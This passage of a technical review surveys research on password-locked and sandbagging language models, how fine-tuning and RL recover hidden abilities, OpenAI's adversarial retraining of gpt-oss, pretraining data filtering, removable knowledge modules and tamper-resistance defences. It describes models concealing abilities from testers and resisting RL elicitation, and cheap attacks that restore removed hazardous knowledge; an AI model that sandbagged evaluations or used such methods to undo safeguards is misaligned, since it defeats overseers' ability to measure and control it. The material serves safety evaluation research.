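Greenblatt and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples weren't much better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which gives the model less information than a whole program does and is easier to memorise.

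The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its performance with the password. On the task of explaining mistakes, it remained far below that level even when trained on good reference answers, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Given their results, such a test could underestimate the newer model's abilities.

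Unlocking one subject also tended to unlock others. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 512 examples from one domain and tested it on the other domains. Training on one branch of mathematics, or on one level of difficulty, restored performance across mathematics. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, training on either one restored both. This happened even when each domain had its own password, although on MMLU the amount of recovery varied by subject. The separate passwords also produced weaker locks, so there was less lost performance to recover.

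If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a developer can't count on separate locks for virology and hacking to fail independently. An attacker might open both using examples from only one subject, whichever has examples that are easier to find.

One experiment suggests that a lock is harder to undo when the model has had it from the start. Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of made-up functions to numbers. Models that learned the password rule from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but they all unlocked eventually, and the number of examples was still small.

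### Recovery from scores alone

Greenblatt and colleagues then took away the examples and gave the model only a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their simplest method, expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the 64 best answers, and they repeat this 50 times. They also tried repeated rounds of DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, but they didn't use GRPO.

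Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. They did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were few good solutions to reinforce. If the model is right once in 100 tries, a round of expert iteration produces about 6 correct answers out of 640. The model then trains on those 6 plus 58 wrong answers chosen at random. When the researchers locked models to produce random text instead of weak attempts, RL had no correct answers to reinforce.

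Fine-tuning on a few answers from a somewhat better model, followed by RL, often reached high performance in fewer steps than RL alone. These answers can be worse than what the model's hidden ability would produce, because they only need to make the model succeed often enough for RL to reinforce its successes. RULE's warm start likewise makes the model refuse often enough for RL to reinforce refusals.

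RL would probably work less well against some real locks than it did in these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak models to attempt each task, so the locked models usually tried and sometimes succeeded. A model trained to refuse might hardly ever make an attempt. If it gave the right answer once in 2,400 tries, as in the earlier example of a capital city, fewer than 3% of groups of 64 answers would contain a correct one. The researchers had also trained their strong models on the tasks before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

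### Later work on elicitation

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of recovery methods on password-locked models and on models locked by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations much as RMU does. Methods that retrain the model generally worked best.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused both types of lock in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got a more mixed result. The table shows accuracy after each attempt for locked versions of two Mistral models, one base and one instruction-trained. The last row shows their own method, which retrains only selected parts of the model.

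| Attempt | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit breaking, base | Circuit breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning of all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Retraining selected parts | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

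No method was best in every column. On the password-locked models, ordinary fine-tuning recovered far less than five examples in the prompt did. A tester who relied on fine-tuning would have estimated the base model's ability at 28%, when a user with no access to the weights could get 58%. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. They may have been poor partly because the training examples were multiple-choice answers, and Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples of that kind.

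Fine-tuning did much better in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A team of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two had password locks, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another team had to work out which models were locked.

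After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and examining their activations, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it got two right. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every locked model. The team still struggled because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been locked.

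Neither training on other tests nor training the models not to refuse unlocked them. This seems to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that unlocking spread from one subject to others. The results probably differ because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on examples from locked subjects, while Taylor and colleagues used tests on which the model already performed normally, so there was little for the training to correct.

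RL can also fail to recover a locked ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models deliberately locked on biosecurity tasks resisted later RL elicitation, while supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples quickly restored the ability.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, because they could have learned little about what a determined misuser could do by retraining the models if they had tested them only as released. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the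 resulting models.

The first step was to remove the refusals with an extra round of RL that rewarded the model for complying. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA. It is the clearest case of RL undoing a lock in a large model, but it was also an easy task for RL, because the judge only had to recognise whether the model had complied.

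They continued the RL with biology questions and exercises and let the model search the web. They then compared the resulting model with a version of o3 without refusals and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
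| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that experts wrote for the test | Worse | Clearly better than the others |

On the long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it refused every one, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even with extra training on that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

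The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates how far ahead gpt-oss was, because OpenAI did not retrain the others in the same way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and it strengthens their case that releasing gpt-oss added little to what was already available. Without that retraining, nobody knew how dangerous the other models could become.

For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 exercises, with a terminal and web access, and tested it on new professional-level exercises. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On harder tests that simulate a whole network, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Supervised fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out the model's abilities added at most four percentage points.

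The two results differ mainly because gpt-oss's hacking ability was not locked. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web access. But gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, and web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. It had already received a lot of RL on similar tasks, so a little more didn't help much.

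The study therefore measures more than recovered knowledge. A score that rises after RL with web access combines knowledge the model was withholding, skills it learned in training and facts it looked up. That total is the right one for deciding whether to release a model, since an attacker doesn't care where an answer comes from, but it doesn't show how much knowledge the model had been withholding.

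OpenAI compared the results with its own risk scale, on which a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, which contributed to the decision to release the original model.

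That conclusion warrants some caution because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools. They note that an attacker could add back hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds beyond existing models, since a series of releases that each add a little could together reach a dangerous level.

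### What has changed since 2025

The comparison with o3 was reassuring because o3 was below High, but the strongest models are now well beyond that level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's weights are not public, but its rating shows that a comparison with o3 is now a poor guide to the limits of AI hacking. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss back were also general, and Anthropic's experience with Opus 5 suggests that hacking ability grows with general ability.

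Retraining a model before release is becoming an expected part of safety testing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing a model's worst-case abilities after adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release.

Some developers now try to limit how much hazardous knowledge can be recovered from their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A study like OpenAI's could measure how much of that drop an attacker could reverse with RL on hacking exercises.

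### What a failed attempt proves

If RL never finds a right answer, the tester can still estimate an upper limit on the model's success rate. When a model fails n times in a row, its success rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Greenblatt and colleagues' version of expert iteration uses 32,000 answers in total. If all of them were wrong, the average success rate would probably be below about 1 in 10,700. This limit applies only to the prompts and settings that the tester used.

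A failed RL run doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. In the mathematics experiment, RL struggled to recover an ability that fine-tuning on a few good examples restored almost completely. A lock that makes correct answers extremely rare can defeat RL while leaving the knowledge in the weights, where an attacker with one good example could recover it. A tester who has any usable examples should therefore try supervised fine-tuning before drawing conclusions from RL's failure.

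A failure is more informative when the model tries, sometimes succeeds and then stops improving. RL then has successes to reinforce, so a plateau suggests a limit on what the model can do with that amount of training. The hacking results for gpt-oss fit this pattern, at least on the exercises it could sometimes solve. The zeros on the simulated networks are weaker evidence about what RL could achieve, because there were no successes to reinforce.

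The tester may also have done the training badly. Greenblatt and colleagues had trouble getting PPO, a widely used RL method, to work on models they knew had the hidden ability. If they had tried only PPO, on models they knew less about, they might have concluded that the models had no hidden ability.

As with fine-tuning, the tester needs to try the same attack on a model whose hidden ability is known to be recoverable, such as a copy locked with a password on a harmless task of similar difficulty. Even if RL unlocks that copy, a failure to recover the hazardous ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Taylor and colleagues caution that password locks may be easier to undo than other ways a model comes to hide what it can do.

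## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model from the start

Training a model to withhold hazardous knowledge leaves that knowledge in the weights, which is why a little retraining can bring it back. The main alternative is to filter hazardous documents out of the training text before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. Anyone who wants the knowledge then has to teach it to the model, which should take more data and computation than recovering knowledge the model already has. But the developer must decide what to leave out before training and can't correct a mistake without training a new model.

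In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the model's accuracy above random guessing by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data and also attacked the filtered models by retraining them.

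### Deep Ignorance

The filter has two stages. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B first extracted key terms such as "pathogen" from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched the training text for these terms and accepted every document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then reject any of the remaining documents that looked hazardous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

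For most of the training text, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting hazardous text through. Only the weaker of their two filters used the classifier, in the last phase of training, where it reduced the share of dropped documents from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. When the models had to rate each answer on its own, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, though not as low as models with circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

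The filtered models did best under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on two passes through the WMDP biology forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had restored the scores of models unlearned with RMU, did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge to recover.

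*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would cost only about $50 in rented computing time, if the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The run uses 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues say that the models resist up to 10,000 steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance.

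A filtered model can also use hazardous information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

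O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model's help, which limits how much this weakness matters. The weakness could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give trusted customers a version of the model connected to a database of the missing material.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training text, hoping this would make the model harder to retrain than just leaving out hazardous knowledge would. This didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because any text about biology helped them guess the answers.

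### Can an ignorant model learn quickly?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that was never trained on a subject will not necessarily be slow to learn it. The paper shows that learning speed depends on the scale of the model's weights as well as on its existing knowledge, and that an attacker can change this scale without changing any of the model's answers.

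A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its answer is the product ab. Each training step moves both weights in the direction that reduces the error, and the amount by which it moves a is proportional to b, and vice versa. A small step of size η therefore changes the answer by roughly:

change in ab ≈ η · (target − ab) · (a² + b²)

Multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 leaves the answer unchanged, but makes a² + b² about eight times as large. The table shows one step with η = 0.01 towards a target of 2.

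| a | b | Answer before the step | Answer after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.020 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.161 |

The same toy model can start out with no knowledge and still learn immediately. If a is 0, the answer is 0 whatever b is. Suppose the target is 1 and the step size is 1. Training reaches the target in one step if it starts from a = 0 and b = 1, but if both weights start at 0, neither ever changes, because the change to each weight is proportional to the other weight.

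Rosati and colleagues generalize this using mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. If hazardous documents played no part in a model's training, its weights have zero mutual information with those documents, and rescaling the weights keeps it at zero. Zero mutual information can't guarantee that a model will need more than one step to learn the subject, because the fastest learner among such models may need only one.

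A model that has zero mutual information with a set of documents may also still know useful things about their subject, since it may have learned much of the background from permitted text. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. Without any earlier training on the task, it learned to recognise two categories of news in about 75 steps, while a copy with random weights needed more than 1,000. A copy that had learned the categories and then unlearned them took about 250 steps. In one run, rescaling cut the number of steps the unlearned copy needed from 280 to 25.

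Large language models contain many products of the form ab. For example, a model multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys to calculate how much each earlier word should influence the next one. An attacker can scale the queries up and the keys down by the same factor without changing their products.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and the one with the stronger filter. They trained each model for 293 steps on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median. The runs differed only in the order of the questions.

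| Model | Score on training questions | Score on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well as the unfiltered one on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model looked more resistant than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that O'Brien and colleagues' results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

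This conclusion is too strong for the experiment. The score on the training questions partly measures how well a model has fitted those particular questions. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6.0, so more than a third of the gap remained. With only 100 held-out questions, even these figures are rough.

The comparison also favours the filtered model, because Rosati and colleagues did not try speeding up the unfiltered one. An attacker would use the fastest version of either model, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each. The slowed model shows that step counts can mislead a tester, but it wouldn't delay an attacker for long, because they could reverse the rescaling.

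The choice of test questions also makes the result hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues had removed WMDP questions that models could guess from the options alone, but Rosati and colleagues used the full set, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model could therefore have scored 45.3% by learning from the 1,172 training questions to choose the longest answer, without learning any biology. The 54.0% after rescaling is harder to explain this way, but with so few test questions it isn't far enough above 46% to rule it out.

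Rosati and colleagues also used a different attack from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific text and then tested whether the models could answer questions, while Rosati and colleagues trained on the questions. Results from 293 steps of training on questions cannot show what rescaling would do to 10,000 steps of training on scientific text. Rosati and colleagues limit the finding to "these runs and budget" and say that filtering may still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

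The mathematical result doesn't depend on any of this, and it means a developer can't promise slow recovery just because a model has never seen the hazardous text. In the toy model, rescaling has the same effect as giving a and b separate learning rates, so the result extends what earlier attacks on unlearned models showed about learning rates. But the exact equivalence applies to plain gradient descent, and most people fine-tune with optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight. Rescaling could have a different effect with those optimisers.

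### Putting each subject in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one set of knowledge. If a vaccine laboratory needs a model with knowledge of virology and the public should have one without it, the developer has to pretrain two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) obtain both from a single training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), comes from a collaboration between Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

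Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a large block of weights that processes the activations. GRAM keeps this block, the core, and adds a small module beside it for each hazardous subject:

output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Here h is the incoming activations, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. The training text must be labeled by subject. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of what the model learns specifically about virology ends up in the module. On general text, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. The developer can later turn off the virology module by setting its switch to 0, or delete it.

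Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it describes the core as frozen while the model trains on hazardous text. In the main experiment, some of the hazardous material updates the core.

Roland and colleagues measure knowledge by how well a model predicts text. Their compute ratio compares a model with a baseline trained on all the data. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text only as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. Ratios for removed subjects stay well above 0 because much of a virology paper is ordinary English, which the model can still predict.

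They first trained a model with 26 million weights on children's stories and gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. With the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the model had a ratio of 0.99 on those stories and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. A model trained without the deadline stories scored 0.65 on them, so switching off the module worked about as well as filtering.

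The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Since each module can be on or off, one training run gives 16 combinations. GRAM again performed close to filtering, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five combinations tested, so it took five times as much computation.

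For comparison, Roland and colleagues used MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model's predictions on forbidden text as uncertain as possible. It suppressed knowledge of the subjects well at first, but a little fine-tuning restored most of it, much as earlier relearning tests would suggest. GRAM held up about as well as filtering. However, this attack used only 512 passages per subject, or about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

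Another method did nearly as well as GRAM in the main comparison. The researchers pretrained a model on general text only, then trained a small add-on for each hazardous subject using LoRA, a common technique for fine-tuning a few extra weights. This is much simpler than GRAM. However, switching on several add-ons at once made the model worse at every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

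GRAM has a clearer advantage when the labels are incomplete. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training text. Filtering and LoRA treated the rest as general text and so trained the core on the hazardous part of it, and the models reached a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. GRAM updated the core and all the modules on unlabelled text, but still kept the ratio at 0.60. The researchers suspect that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it absorbs most of what the model learns from similar text, even if that text is unlabelled. This could matter a great deal in practice, because no filter finds every hazardous document.

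Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects, while their general performance stayed close to the baseline's. This happened even though larger models might be expected to be better at working out missing facts from related ones. Roland and colleagues tentatively suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can get from any text, while more of a large model's improvement on virology text comes from knowing virology.

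Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used 512 passages throughout, even as the models and their training text grew. An attacker who used more passages against larger models might do better. The results for the models with 2 and 5 billion weights come from single runs, and at 5 billion GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to the settings. How well a model predicts text is also only an indirect measure of whether it can help someone with a dangerous task.

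How much protection GRAM gives depends on what the developer does with the modules. If it deletes them before an open-weight release, an attacker has to teach the model the subject, as with filtering. If it only switches them off for ordinary customers, anyone who steals the complete weights gets the hazardous knowledge too. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as RL, would weaken the separation between the core and the modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure that it ever will.

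### Filtering models of proteins and DNA

Some biological models train on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and some can propose new sequences. Refusal training doesn't suit models that output numbers or sequences instead of conversational replies, and developers typically release the weights, so filtering the training data has become the usual safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

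Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the most careful test of this practice. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a protein model, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some versions on the full set of proteins and others on data that left out all viral proteins, or only those from narrower groups such as viruses that infect humans. They could then compare each filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, which testers of released models can almost never do.

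One of their tests compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements of their effects. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, its average correlation with the measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins and 0.232 for others. With viral proteins filtered out of the training data, the gains were 0.071 and 0.231. Filtering removed almost two-thirds of the gain from increasing the model's size for viral proteins and almost none of it for others, which fits Roland and colleagues' finding that filtering has a larger effect on larger models.

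However, the effect varied widely between viruses. Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models handled best. For the largest models, retroviruses were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had made these predictions worse, and in some other families performance barely changed. A developer who looked only at the average might think that filtering had affected all viruses.

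The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, and the lost performance returned. The table shows how much computation it took to restore a model's ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations).

| Size of model | Computation needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| 35 million weights | Under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
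| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

For the largest model, this takes 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a high-end chip, and costs $47 to $79. It uses less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The models became slightly worse at other proteins, but that wouldn't matter to an attacker interested only in viruses.

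Undoing the filtering costs more for larger models, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle at much larger sizes. But protein models are small compared with language models, and protein researchers value them partly because they are cheap to run and adapt.

Tests of Evo 2, a model that people actually use, provide similar evidence. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, presents these tests, which were run by Scale AI, Princeton and other institutions. According to Scale AI, the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 regained a filtered ability after 50 steps of fine-tuning, which took less than an hour on one H100 GPU. The researchers also suggest that some of the hazardous knowledge was already present in the model's internal layers. If so, Evo 2 presumably learned it from the sequences left in its training data.

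GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes another experiment, in which researchers partly restored Evo 2's abilities by fine-tuning it on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans. Maiwald and colleagues point out that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is hard to say how much the fine-tuning restored.

GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. The main obstacles have been the time and skill needed to retrain the model, and AI agents that write code could reduce both. Obtaining the data is less of an obstacle in this field because much of the excluded material is in public databases.

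### Filtering only the later stages

Moonshot AI tried a limited form of filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and which has nearly 3 trillion weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, most notably RL. Moonshot therefore didn't filter the model from the start, and whatever K3 had learned about hacking was still in the weights when the new training began.

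As this training progressed, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general text used between pretraining and the final stages, and to security tasks among the RL exercises. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming material. It also trained a version without these cuts, which allows a rare direct measurement of their effect.

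Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an exploit that lets it run code of its choice. Constantin reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
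| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Most of the rest presumably came from the model getting better at programming in general, which is also how Anthropic explained the rise in Claude Opus 5's hacking scores. A developer can filter out virology and keep most of what makes a model useful, but filtering out everything that helps with hacking would remove much of the model's programming ability.

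Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid raising the level of hacking ability available in open models, which is more modest than making the model safe. By Moonshot's own measurements, DeepSeek's model was already better at hacking than the version Moonshot released. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models, because the test is internal to Moonshot.

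## Making a finished model harder to retrain

A developer who doesn't want to pretrain a new model on filtered text can try to change an existing model's weights so that retraining brings the hazardous knowledge back slowly or not at all. Researchers call this tamper resistance. It matters most for open-weight models, because their developer can't reapply the unlearning after each round of retraining, which is the remedy McKinney and colleagues tested for fine-tuning services.

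### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which practises against simulated attackers. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method. Then, in each of 750 rounds, the training program simulates attacks of up to 64 fine-tuning steps on the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attacks would have achieved less:

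minimise λ₁ · average of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are still uncertain, and R measures damage to the model's other abilities. Tracing how each original weight affects the result of a whole attack would take too much computation, so TAR instead finds the change that would lower L at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

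The choice of L mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacked model's error on hazardous text, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell again, so the attack still succeeded. Training for uncertainty (high entropy) instead eventually made the model resist the attack for its full length.

TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B against 26 attacks in biology, most of them 500 steps long. In the table, "general knowledge" means MMLU without the biology-related subjects.

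| Model | General knowledge | WMDP biology before attack | WMDP biology after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | – |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The average recovered share is 86% for RMU and 17% for TAR. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, which would be a large loss for a commercial model. Some attacks on TAR also worked despite the low average, and an attacker needs only one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against some learning rates that weren't used in its training, and against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights. The later sweep of learning rates confirmed the first weakness.

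### Making each training step overshoot

Rosati and colleagues ran that sweep in the paper that introduced their own defence, SpecDef. SpecDef changes the weights, without any rehearsal, so that ordinary training steps are far too big.

In the toy model whose answer is the product ab, multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 made learning faster. With a factor of 10,000, a step of the same size (0.01) towards a target of 2 changes the answer from 1 to about a million. The attacker can take much smaller steps, but then most weights in a real network hardly move, and steps below a certain size have no useful effect.

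SpecDef does this to a few of the model's weight matrices. It replaces a matrix W with two:

W = C · W′

W′ is W with its strongest directions multiplied by a large number, such as 10,000, and C is an extra layer that scales them back down. The model's answers stay practically the same, and general test scores changed by at most about one point. Modifying ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights this way takes less than 15 seconds.

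In the test on WMDP biology, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already gone through unlearning. Fine-tuning made the model unusable within about ten steps at all five learning rates. More advanced training algorithms also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

However, SpecDef blocks harmless retraining just as effectively. This is a serious drawback, because the ability to adapt a model is a large part of why people want open weights.

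The approach also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. Rosati and colleagues prove that the attacker can restore normal training speed by making the model larger, and that this applies to a broad class of defences that slow training down. In a small model with every layer protected, a multiplier of 100,000 forced the attacker to make the model about 4 times as large. Increasing the multiplier a hundredfold, to 10 million, raised that only to about 10 times. They therefore recommend the approach for preventing accidental damage to safeguards, but say that it offers little protection against well-resourced attackers.

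### Flattening the ground around the model

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that awkward curvature isn't enough by itself. If the error on harmful text falls steeply from the released weights, an attacker can make quick progress anyway. Their method, BECON, therefore also flattens the slope. It minimises:

A + λ₁ · P + λ₂ · (smallest ‖g‖²) − λ₃ · (largest ‖g‖²)

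A is the error on examples of safe answers. P is the amount by which one short step of harmful training would reduce the error on harmful text, so making P small creates a plateau. Each g is the slope of the error on a different small batch of harmful examples, and its squared length gives an estimate of curvature that takes little compute. Widening the gap between the smallest and largest estimates makes the error surface a long, narrow valley, where training tends to bounce between the sides instead of moving along the bottom.

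The plateau term seems to account for most of the reduction in harmful answers. In a simulated fine-tuning service where a fifth of the customer's examples were harmful, an ordinary model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts after fine-tuning. Adding only the curvature terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%.

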